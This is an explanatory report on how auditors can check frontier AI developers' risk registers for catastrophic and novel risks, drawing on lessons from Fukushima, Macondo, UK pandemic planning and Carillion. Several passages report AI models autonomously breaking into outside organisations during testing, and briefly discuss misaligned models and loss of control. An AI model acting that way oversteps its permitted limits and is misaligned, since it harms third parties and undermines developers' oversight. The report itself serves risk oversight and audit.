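# Auditing AI risk registers for catastrophic and novel risks

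## What a risk register is and what AI developers publish in its place

A risk register lists the risks an organisation has found, who is responsible for each one, how serious it is and what the organisation is doing about it. Hospitals, banks, railways and government departments keep registers, usually in a spreadsheet or database, and boards use them to decide where money and attention should go. AI developers have the same reasons to keep one. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have a further reason, because some of the harms their models could cause are enormous and some have never happened before. An auditor of such a company's register therefore wants to know whether it covers hazards that are very unlikely but very severe, and hazards that have no precedent.

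Risk identification produces the list, before any scoring. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining risk identification as the process of "finding, recognising and describing risks".

### The parts of an entry

Each row of a risk register is an entry covering one risk. Its description should link a hazard, an event and a consequence. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as a pathogen or a model that can give expert help with one. An event is something that happens because of the hazard, such as someone getting that help and acting on it. The consequence is the harm that follows. Weak registers tend to describe only the hazard. An entry such as "biological weapons" names a topic without specifying an event, so nobody can assign it a probability.

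The remaining fields are the cause, the owner, the likelihood, the severity, the controls, the remaining risk and the review date. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines the risk owner as the person responsible for managing a particular risk. Likelihood is how probable the event is over a stated period, and severity is how bad the consequences would be. Controls are measures that change the likelihood or the severity. Remaining risk, which risk managers usually call residual risk, is what is left once the controls are working. In safety-critical industries, the owner then decides what to do about it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier AI, describes the choice as accepting the risk or spending more to reduce it.

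The table below shows two invented entries for the same hazard, one weak and one strong. The classifiers in the table are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones.

| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Biological misuse | A person with basic biology training uses the model to make and release a known pathogen, killing more than 50 people |
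| Cause | Bad actors | The model corrects laboratory mistakes that would otherwise stop an amateur, and safeguards are absent or the user gets round them |
| Owner | Safety team | The head of safeguards, by name |
| Likelihood | Low | Before controls, 1% to 5% a year; six outside biologists gave estimates in September 2026 and disagreed widely |
| Severity | High | 50 to several thousand deaths |
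| Controls | Classifiers in place | Classifiers run on all public products and stopped 97% of attacks in the November 2026 test; they do not yet run in contractors' tools |
| Remaining risk | Acceptable | 0.2% to 1% a year, above the company's limit of 0.1%; the owner has not accepted it and has funds to cover contractors' tools by January 2027 |
| Review date | Ongoing | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the company releases a new model or a test defeats a safeguard |

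The strong entry may still be wrong, since its likelihood rests on six people who disagreed, but an auditor can check it. The auditor can ask for the biologists' estimates and the November test results, and can ask the head of safeguards about the budget. The auditor can also ask why the estimated risk falls only by a factor of five when the classifiers stop 97% of test attacks. Two plausible answers are that a determined attacker tries more than once and that the contractors' tools have no filter. The weak entry gives an auditor nothing specific to check, since "low" might mean one in twenty or one in a million.

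The controls field needs particular scrutiny. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first deployed models with biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. During those eleven months, the entry "classifiers in place" would have been accurate for the public products but misleading about the company as a whole. Even a control that runs everywhere may be hard to rate. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many controls for frontier AI are recent and some have no sustained record in real conditions, so developers cannot document their reliability as confidently as older industries can.

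### What an auditor needs besides the entries

A list of risks doesn't show how the company identified them. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also document the scope, assumptions and methods used to identify the risks, and "versioned changes over time". An audit for missing risks depends heavily on this information.

A register's scope comes first because it determines which risks count as missing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document explaining how the company meets its legal duties, applies to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. If a register with the same scope had no entry for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) working inside the company's own research teams, the people who compiled it would still have followed their instructions. An auditor would have to object to the scope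 instead.

A register should record assumptions for a similar reason, because probably nobody will check an assumption that everyone takes for granted. If the register states that contractors' tools have the same filters as public products, someone can check whether they do.

Ziosi and colleagues describe several methods that other industries use to identify risks. In the structured what-if technique, a group works through a set of prompt words about a system and asks what would happen if, for example, the timing or the amount were wrong. A fishbone diagram starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to possible causes. Two registers could have identical entries even if one came from an afternoon's meeting and the other from months of such work plus testing. A risk's absence from the second register is much better evidence that someone considered it and had a reason to leave it out.

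Dated versions let an auditor check whether a developer listed a risk before or after it materialised. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (Chan, 2026). According to a letter to the company from members of Congress, the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A register entry for models attacking real systems during tests would therefore be evidence of foresight if it dated from March, but not if it dated from August.

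### Catastrophic risks and novel risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. A standard example is a biological attack by an amateur with a model's help. Developers set different thresholds. OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for such risks, reserves the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company covers legal thresholds in separate documents. An attack that killed 200 people in one city would far exceed OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's. An auditor therefore has to know which definition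 a register uses before calling a missing risk an omission.

A novel risk is one with no precedent, or one absent from the developer's existing categories. The break-ins during testing are an example of the second kind. OpenAI's published risk taxonomy has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The cyber category covers models that enable attacks, chiefly by helping malicious people. The loss-of-control category covers models that humans cannot reliably direct, including those that autonomously do things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. A model that breaks into a real company during a test has no malicious user and may not steal anything. The break-in could fit the broader wording about models that humans cannot reliably direct, but a team that used the four headings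 as a checklist could easily have missed it.

A risk can be catastrophic or novel without being both. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would let a thief run it without safeguards. This could be catastrophic, but it isn't novel, because developers have worried about it for years. The break-ins were novel but not catastrophic. Risks also stop being novel over time. Since July 2026, no developer can plausibly call the risk of such break-ins unforeseeable.

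### What developers publish instead

No frontier developer's internal register had become public by early December 2026. Outsiders have other documents, which overlap with a register to varying degrees.

| Document | What it covers | What outsiders can see in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide risk register | All the risks the company has recorded, including legal and commercial ones | Nothing, as a matter of course |
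| Safety framework | The rules: which catastrophic risks the company assesses, what triggers safeguards, who decides | The published text, at developers that have one |
| Model-level risk assessment | Tests and analysis of a particular model | Mostly the developer's own summary |
| System card | That summary, published when a model launches | The whole card |
| Risk report | An argument, across several models, about how much catastrophic risk remains | A public version with redactions |

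AI developers most often publish safety frameworks in place of risk registers. California law requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had none. The institute urged Mistral to publish a full one.

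A framework contains rules in place of a register's estimates. OpenAI, for instance, sorts capabilities into three tiers for each of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risk. A model reaches the second biological tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm in these areas, but the framework includes no such estimates. OpenAI also writes that it documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Those records would correspond closely to the remaining-risk and review fields of a register entry. OpenAI puts the results of its assessments into a model report and publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch, so the public gets an account of one model at one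 time.

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a published register of catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the latest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, the company has committed to issue a report every three to six months. Each report must explain how the company chose the threats it assesses, what it knows about each model's capabilities and behaviour, which safeguards it has and how well they work, and how much risk remains. These contents correspond to most of the fields in a register entry, and the account of how Anthropic chose its threats provides part of the record of methods that Ziosi and colleagues ask for. The policy's list of required contents does not include an owner for each threat.

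The reports go into much more depth than a register would. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes nearly sixty pages, not counting the appendix, to misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. That analysis rests on eight claims, including that the company's own "threat modeling is sufficient".

They are also much narrower. Anthropic's first report under its current policy, published in February 2026, focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August report covers autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd to leave cyber risk out of the core threats, though he understood the argument that it was not catastrophic enough on its own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, wrote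 in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the February report's argument about automated research missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Critics can find gaps like these in the public reports, but they cannot tell whether the internal register has the same gaps. Anthropic may track cyber risk in a dozen entries that no outsider has read, and a risk prominent in a public report may have no owner or review date inside the company.

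One public document, Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus, does cover risks across a whole company. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the prospectus's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and covers the chance that the company's technology could endanger humanity. Lawyers write such sections to warn investors, and by convention the sections don't list owners, controls or review dates. Auditors can still check a company's register against its prospectus and ask why the register omits any risk that the company warned shareholders about.

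Some outsiders see more than the public does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers risks from the companies' internal use of AI. METR says this access was more direct than in its previous evaluations. Anthropic has also committed to give at least one external reviewer a nearly unredacted risk report whenever the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version is significantly redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an external review of all or part of a report. Regardless of external review, at least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted version. All of this access depends on the companies' consent or policies. Members of Congress have also requested information from Anthropic, and in the letter about the break-ins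 they called the company's unwillingness to provide it "deeply concerning".

### Who audits

Internal audit is a department, or a contractor in its place, that examines the company's own governance, risk management and controls. It reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it checks. It provides assurance, which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, define as evidence-backed statements that governance, risk management and controls are effective. Internal auditors are best placed to read the whole register, since they are meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. It is unclear how many frontier developers use them for this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit, but a company may have an audit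 department that its framework doesn't mention.

Outside auditors usually see less than people inside the company do. Their work on frontier AI has mostly concerned specific technical matters, such as a model's dangerous capabilities or a company's information security, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that it extended to company-wide governance. Anthropic's policy does provide for a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. That review would check whether a risk report came out on time, but not whether the report missed a risk.

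Regulators work from the documents the law entitles them to. In describing its duties in California and the EU, OpenAI lists its framework, model reports and incident reports, but does not mention a risk register.

### The example register

There is no real register to consult, so the worked examples use an invented one, which has 60 entries and belongs to an imaginary frontier developer. The company counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

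| Group | Entries | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Operational, legal and commercial | 46 | Data-centre outages, chip shortages, copyright suits, loss of key staff and similar |
| Misuse and model behaviour | 10 | Fraud, harassment, leaks of personal data, false medical advice and similar |
| Catastrophic | 4 | Biological weapons assistance; large-scale cyberattack; loss of control over an agent; theft of model weights |

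The proportions are not an estimate of what real registers contain, because the data are not public. A count of four entries in sixty alone is little evidence of how thoroughly a company has examined these risks. A single entry on biological weapons can represent months of careful work, and a company could split that risk into twenty rows without learning anything new about it.

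## How risk registers missed disasters that later struck their owners

AI developers keep their risk registers private, so outsiders can't compare an old register with what later went wrong. Other industries offer better evidence because official inquiries into large disasters can demand internal documents. Several have examined the lists of risks that an organisation kept beforehand, including the inquiries into the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Macondo oil-well blowout, Britain's preparations for a pandemic and the collapse of the construction company Carillion. Some of these lists were not strictly risk registers, but they served much the same purpose.

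The registers failed in five ways: the risk was missing, it was filed under the wrong kind of harm, it was described with too mild a scenario, its entry was out of date, or the entry was accurate and current but nobody acted on it. Most of the cases show more than one of these failures.

### Absent from the list

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Four reactors lost power, explosions followed, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, the electricity company TEPCO, had held meetings about the risks of nuclear power. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry, NAIIC, reported that the company defined those risks as a loss of public trust and a fall in the reactors' operating rates, and that a severe accident "never appeared in TEPCO's list of risks".

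Since 2006, TEPCO and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had shared information that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that a tsunami larger than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor core.

TEPCO told the commission that its central risk meetings had no reason to record nuclear safety because the department at the plant dealt with it. Large organisations often keep several lists, and head office doesn't need every engineering detail, but an auditor who heard this explanation should still have gone to the plant, asked for its entry on severe accidents, and checked whether anyone at head office read it. The auditor would have found a serious gap, because Japan's measures against severe accidents, according to NAIIC, covered internal causes such as operator error but left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

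When someone raised the tsunami risk, TEPCO considered whether it might lead to a shutdown of existing reactors or weaken the company's position in lawsuits. This resembles what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls secondary risk management, which deals with the risk of blame instead of the harm itself. The tsunami risk was therefore not just partly absent but also partly filed under the wrong kind of risk.

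A written reason for leaving out a risk can reassure an auditor too much, because it may have been written after the decision, as happened before the Fukushima disaster. According to NAIIC, NISA told operators that they could disregard a station blackout, a loss of the plant's alternating-current power, because it thought one unlikely and considered existing safeguards sufficient. It then had the operators write a report justifying the omission. An auditor who read only the report would have seen a reasoned exclusion, and would have had to compare the dates to discover that the justification came after the decision.

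### Filed under the wrong kind of harm

The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out on 20 April 2010. Eleven men died on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, and its contractor Transocean owned the rig. BOEMRE, the US offshore regulator at the time, described BP's risk register in unusual detail in its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011).

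BP had good rules on paper. A company standard from January 2009 required each facility to keep a risk register with a plan for managing the risks, and required managers to look for places where workers had become used to a risk. The Macondo engineers had a register, but they kept it in their own spreadsheet instead of the web-based tool BP recommended.

The engineers listed 23 risks while planning the well. Their spreadsheet had eight categories, including health and safety, environmental and reputation, but they used only cost, production and schedule. They categorized a well-control problem as a cost risk. Well control means containing the pressure of underground oil and gas, and a blowout is a complete loss of that control.

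Listing a risk as a cost influences which consequences people estimate and who reads the entry. The risk's owner will tend to compare it with other costs and may leave out the rare case in which people die. The label probably does fit most well-control problems, which end in delay and expense, and engineers who had dealt with many of them might naturally think of them that way. BOEMRE did not show that the label changed any particular decision.

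The regulator did find other signs that the team paid more attention to money. It reviewed the 2009 performance evaluations of 13 BP employees involved in the well, and 12 of them included cost savings as a specific measure. BP's drilling staff had no comparable measure for occupational safety.

An auditor with no knowledge of drilling could have found the problem in a few minutes by sorting the spreadsheet by category. That would have shown 23 risks for a deepwater exploration well, none of them under health and safety.

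### Represented by too mild a scenario

Before COVID-19, British officials had an entry for new infectious diseases. It described an outbreak that would kill a few hundred people.

The UK Cabinet Office kept a classified assessment of national risks and published a simpler version called the National Risk Register. Officials grouped similar risks and represented each group by a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", which was meant to be challenging but plausible. Infectious disease in humans had two such scenarios. Heather Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs, compares them. In the table below, casualties are people harmed but not killed.

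| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million casualties | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

The register had no scenario with between 1,000 and 750,000 deaths, and its only pandemic scenario was for influenza. Officials assumed that this scenario would represent all pandemics well enough. The coronavirus that arrived in 2020 had caused more than 7 million reported deaths worldwide by March 2024.

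Two choices made the second scenario mild. The first was to base it entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. An expert committee had advised the health department that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The department used the SARS figures anyway, and its estimates did not reflect the committee's uncertainty.

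The second choice was about which controls to assume. In 2019 officials assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a new disease, and Hallett infers from the similar figures that they assumed the same in earlier years. The influenza scenario included no countermeasures, so its estimate of harm wasn't comparable with one that assumed a control had worked.

It is doubtful that the UK had the controls it claimed. Between 2008 and 2019, the national assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked the government for this plan, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, one for SARS and one for MERS, a related disease. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

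An auditor in 2019 could have noticed much of this without predicting a coronavirus. The auditor could have compared the two entries, seen the gap between them, asked whether each figure was for the risk before or after controls, and asked to see the SARS plan.

The omission came from the way officials grouped the diseases, not from the government's cut-off for unlikely events. The 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years, but after SARS and MERS, the chance of a coronavirus pandemic was almost certainly higher than that.

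Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible, told the inquiry that her team lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. She also said that no government can plan for everything, so the UK tried to build capabilities it could adapt quickly. These are reasonable points, and an AI developer could make them too, since it can't write a separate entry for every way someone might misuse a model. But one more scenario, for a new respiratory virus that spreads as widely as influenza, would have filled most of the gap. The government's 2022 assessment includes more generic pandemic scenarios.

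### Out of date

The Macondo engineers stopped using their risk register for analysis on 20 June 2009, ten months before the blowout. BOEMRE concluded that the team used the register to design the well but not to manage daily drilling.

Many of the important decisions came later. BOEMRE listed seven operational decisions from the weeks before the blowout. All seven saved money and time, and BOEMRE judged that five increased risk. One was to use six centralisers instead of 21. Centralisers keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Another of the five was to skip a test of the cement's quality. BOEMRE found no evidence that anyone had put these decisions through the register or BP's other formal risk assessments. It also found no explicit statement that the team was knowingly trading safety for money.

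The June 2009 register was out of date by April 2010 because the plan kept changing. It might still have been good if the work had stayed the same. Three days before the blowout, BP's John Guide wrote that so many last-minute changes had left the supervisors on the rig feeling they were "flying by the seat of our pants". To find this defect, an auditor has to compare the date of the last real analysis with a record of changes in the activity.

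A newer register can also be less informative than an older one. The Welsh Government's 2014 corporate register named pandemic influenza as one of five examples of national hazards. Its 2019 register did not consider pandemic influenza specifically and covered all civil emergencies with the term "disruption event". Andrew Goodall, the Welsh Government's top civil servant, accepted that the risks were "too generalised" and had probably given inappropriate assurance.

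Northern Ireland had the simpler problem. Its government did not update its assessment of national emergencies between 2013 and January 2020.

A new assessment can also be based on old information. Construction Management's *MPs question government's Carillion risk assessment* reported that MPs were concerned that the government had used out-of-date accounts to assess the risks of large contracts with Carillion. An auditor who checked only the assessment's date would miss this.

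### Listed but not acted on

Northern Ireland's health department did record the right risk in its 2018/19 register, which Hallett quotes: health and social care services might be unable to respond to an emergency "due to inadequate planning and preparedness". But the department took too little action before the pandemic, and the inquiry heard that it lacked the resources.

Carillion is a more complicated example. The company built roads and hospitals, served school meals and employed about 43,000 people. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with nearly £7 billion of liabilities and £29 million in cash, according to *Carillion* (2018), a report by two House of Commons committees. Six months earlier it had cut the value of its contracts by £845 million. The board blamed sudden problems with key contracts.

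The managers of Carillion's construction business kept a total of what they called hard risks, meaning money in the budget forecasts that they thought the company was unlikely to recover. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2026), found that they reported around £172 million of hard risks to the chief executive and the finance director in August and October 2016. By April 2017 the total was just over £310 million.

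Other employees had found similar problems. Senior commercial or finance staff at Carillion peer-reviewed about 100 contracts a year. In November 2016, reviewers concluded that the contract to build the Royal Liverpool Hospital was making a loss. Management overrode them and assumed a healthy profit in the company's accounts. The Construction Index's *Carillion report* (2018), which reproduces the committees' conclusions, puts the difference between the two assessments at around £53 million. In July 2017, Carillion admitted a loss of the same size on the hospital.

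The accounting firm Deloitte was Carillion's internal auditor. Michael Jones, a Deloitte partner, told a House of Commons hearing that the firm had produced about 80 reports and 350 recommendations in three years. Deloitte graded its reports red, amber or green, and red was very unusual. After the July 2017 announcement, Jones's team went back to the peer reviews of the 50 or so contracts involved and found that a good proportion of the reviews had been more pessimistic than the figures management used.

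Jones said that his job was to assess Carillion's controls, using a sample agreed with the board's audit committee, and that Deloitte did not look at the financial numbers. Internal auditors often divide the work this way. As a result, Deloitte could see that Carillion had a system of peer review, but not how managers used the results. The committees concluded that Deloitte had been unable or unwilling to identify the risks for the board, or too ready to ignore them.

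The external auditor, KPMG, did look at the numbers but had similar trouble acting on known risks. The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, found failings in many parts of KPMG's work. The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* notes that many were in areas already identified as having a significant risk of misstatement.

Cass Business School's *Roads to Ruin* (2011), a study of corporate disasters written for the risk managers' association Airmic, described this problem years before Carillion's collapse. One of its themes was a "glass ceiling" for risk information, which Cass Knowledge, the school's own summary, defines as the inability of risk managers and internal auditors to report on risks that come from people above them. FM magazine's *Understanding the causes of corporate failure* gives the example of the French bank Société Générale, where compliance staff raised concerns about the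 trader Jérôme Kerviel to no effect. Carillion's reviewers could report that a contract was losing money, but they couldn't make the executives use their figure.

An auditor can't find this defect by reading the register alone, because the entry may be excellent. The auditor has to choose some entries that contain bad news and find out who received them, what that person decided and whether any spending or plans changed. If senior managers rejected a warning, the auditor should find out whether the board knew.

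### The five patterns in an AI developer's register

All five defects could occur in the example register, the invented one with 60 entries. The details in this table are also invented.

| Pattern | What the auditor might find | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No entry covers models breaking into outside systems during tests | The company's incident log |
| Wrong kind of harm | The entry on data-centre outages counts only lost revenue, although hospitals rely on the model | A list of customers and what they use the model for |
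| Too mild | The entry headed "large-scale cyberattack" estimates the cost of one company losing its network for a day | The company's own threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Out of date | Staff last analysed loss of control before the company gave agents access to its own code | The record of when the company deployed agents, and where |
| Not acted on | The same overdue security work appears under theft of model weights in four successive versions | Budgets and work records |

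Most of the evidence in the right-hand column comes from outside the register. This was also true of the historical cases, except for the missing safety category at Macondo and the gap between the two British disease scenarios. An auditor who receives only the register will probably miss several of these defects.

### Hindsight and selection

The defects in these cases look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. In March 2010, Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects ships and offshore rigs, audited Transocean and found that rig crews "don't always know what they don't know". That looks like a clear warning after the blowout, but BOEMRE reports that the auditors also called the Deepwater Horizon's safety culture "robust, largely fair, and inclusive" and praised its leadership and the trust between its teams. A manager who read the audit that month would have found reasons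 for both concern and reassurance.

The criticism was more useful than the praise, which was general, because it specifically concerned how hazards were identified. Supervisors told the auditors that plans for individual tasks did not always identify the major hazards, and that crews sometimes missed new hazards as the work went on. An auditor assessing whether the register was complete should have given these comments more weight than a good overall rating.

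The best protection against hindsight is to use only evidence that existed before the disaster. Several government departments and witnesses described COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. She also had dated warnings about the government's methods:

- In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that people would treat a reasonable worst-case scenario as a prediction.
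- In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that officials made uneven use of the national assessment when deciding how to prevent risks.
- In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote that the assessment did not adequately capture how one risk could amplify another.

None of these warnings predicted a coronavirus pandemic. Walport even recommended in his letter that the prime minister approve the 2013 assessment. Experts across the Western world thought influenza was the greatest threat of this kind, and Hallett agrees that it still is. In 2019 an auditor could fairly have reported that the entry for new diseases had no severe scenario, but could not have said that the omission would soon matter.

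Outsiders could see some of the danger at Carillion before it collapsed, although the investment company Standard Life acted on it earlier than other investors. Euan Stirling of Standard Life told a House of Commons hearing that his company began selling its Carillion shares in late 2015 because Carillion's debts were growing and its profits were not turning into cash.

Selection is a harder problem. Each inquiry exists because a disaster happened, and *Roads to Ruin* likewise studied only failures, 18 of them. Knowing whether a defect predicts disaster also requires knowing how common it is in organisations that had no disaster. Suppose that 80% of organisations struck by a disaster had misfiled the risk beforehand. If 80% of all other organisations misfile such risks, the defect predicts nothing. If only 20% do, it is a warning sign but still a weak basis for a forecast. With a disaster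 rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, finding the defect would raise the estimate to about 4 in 1,000. These percentages are invented because none of the inquiries measured how common the defects are elsewhere.

Airmic later commissioned Cranfield School of Management to study resilient companies, partly to see whether they simply lacked the weaknesses described in *Roads to Ruin*. The researchers found five shared principles of resilience but no single solution. The study helps a little, but choosing companies because they succeeded creates the opposite bias. It also can't show how often a good register prevented a disaster, because nobody holds an inquiry into an accident that didn't happen.

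So the cases are weak evidence that fixing a register would have prevented the disaster. BP could have filed its well-control risk under health and safety and still misread the crucial pressure test on the day of the blowout. The cases are much better evidence that registers can mislead the people who rely on them, and that an auditor can sometimes detect this in advance. An auditor can report that a catastrophic risk is wrongly filed as a cost without forecasting a catastrophe.

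Studying near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly avoids the selection problem because they leave records without a disaster. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, oil or gas entered the Macondo well and the Deepwater Horizon's crew failed to notice for about half an hour. BP did not investigate why detection took so long. An auditor who visited later that month and asked what the team had changed in its risk register as a result would have found that nobody had used the register for analysis since June 2009.

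## Whether an auditor can judge a register complete

An auditor can prove that a register leaves out a particular risk, but not that it is complete. Financial auditors face a similar question when they check a company's accounts, and they have a good method for answering it. That method works for hazards that have left a record somewhere, but not for hazards that have never occurred.

### How financial auditors test completeness

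When managers publish financial statements, they implicitly make several claims, which auditors call assertions. *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines the completeness assertion as the claim that the statements include every transaction and account they should. The existence assertion is the reverse claim, that everything in the statements is real.

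Auditors test these two claims in opposite directions. To test whether recorded sales are real, an auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and looks for the orders and dispatch notes behind them. To test whether the ledger is complete, the auditor starts from the orders and looks for the entries. ACCA, an international accountancy body, stresses this difference in its guidance for students, because an auditor who samples from the ledger cannot find a sale that is missing from it. Qualified auditors also make the mistake of testing completeness from the ledger. ACCA lists this among the common deficiencies in its recent reviews of audit work, and suggests sampling from sales orders or till rolls instead.

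The starting document is most useful when someone outside the company produced it. A supplier's statement shows what the supplier believes the company owes, so an auditor can use it to find bills the company hasn't recorded. The completeness test for cash in McGraw Hill's auditing textbook is the bank reconciliation, which compares the company's books with the bank's figures.

### Why hazards have no equivalent of a bank statement

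A hazard that hasn't yet harmed anyone may leave no records, unlike a delivery, which both the supplier and the customer document. No outsider has a complete list of the risks an AI developer has taken on.

Some hazards leave records, and auditors can use ordinary methods to check whether the register includes them. They can look for a register entry matching each event in the company's incident log, then do the same with test reports, complaints and written warnings from staff. In the invented example register, this would reveal the missing entry for models breaking into outside systems, which auditors could not find by checking only the 60 existing entries.

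Incident records only cover hazards that have already caused incidents. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) discuss a measure of how many of the hazards in accident reports an earlier analysis had found. They warn that a true figure is very hard to get, because accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the end of the system's life. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases have the further weakness of depending on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

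Testing the model helps with frequent harms but not much with rare ones. If 1,000 independent trials produce no harmful result, an auditor can be 95% confident that the harm rate in such trials is below about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that rate could still mean up to about 3,000 harmful results daily. Kaur (2026) worked out the limit more generally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and compared eight sets of tests with it. The tests were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for a system's weaknesses, doesn't imply that the risks are low.

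### Four conclusions an auditor can reach

Without a bank statement for hazards, an auditor can still reach four narrower conclusions.

| Conclusion | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register omits a specific risk | A risk that falls within the scope and matters under the criteria, but has no entry | A finding of fact that the company has to answer | Whether other risks are missing |
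| The register covers a stated list | An entry, or a good reason for having none, for every item on the list | Completeness against that list on that date | Risks that the list's compilers missed |
| The company searched well | Records of who searched, how, and which activities they covered, with part of the search repeated | Confidence about the kinds of hazard that such a search can find | Hazards that the methods tend to miss |
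| The search missed roughly a certain number | Two or more independent searches | A rough count of missing hazards similar to those found | Hazards that are much harder to find, and how severe they are |

The easiest conclusion for an auditor to defend is that the register omits a specific risk, because one example proves it. The company can still dispute whether that risk belonged in the register. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is unclear which hazardous events frontier developers should identify and asks who should decide, so the auditor needs criteria agreed beforehand.

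The second conclusion depends on the quality of the list, which might come from a regulator or a public repository of AI risks. Koessler and Schuett, cited by Ziosi and colleagues, warn that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness when no data support them. A company's register could match all 50 items on a list compiled before AI agents were common and still omit the risks from agents.

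Judging the search itself takes more work, and the chemical industry has long experience of it. The industry's standard method for finding hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, there were more flow than intended, or none. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads these studies, reports that when teams miss accidents, it is mostly because they never analyse start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It says that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen during such non-routine work, yet more than 80% of the thousands of studies it has audited left it out. The consultancy sells these studies and gives no data, so the percentages deserve some caution.

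An AI auditor can look for the same gap. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during testing, not while customers were using them. The auditor can list everything the company does with a model, including training, testing, internal use and contractors' work, and check that someone searched for hazards in each. This is close to a true completeness test, because the auditor can use project records and computing bills, rather than the register, to find out what the company does. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report on a chemical plant, Taylor similarly said that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated.

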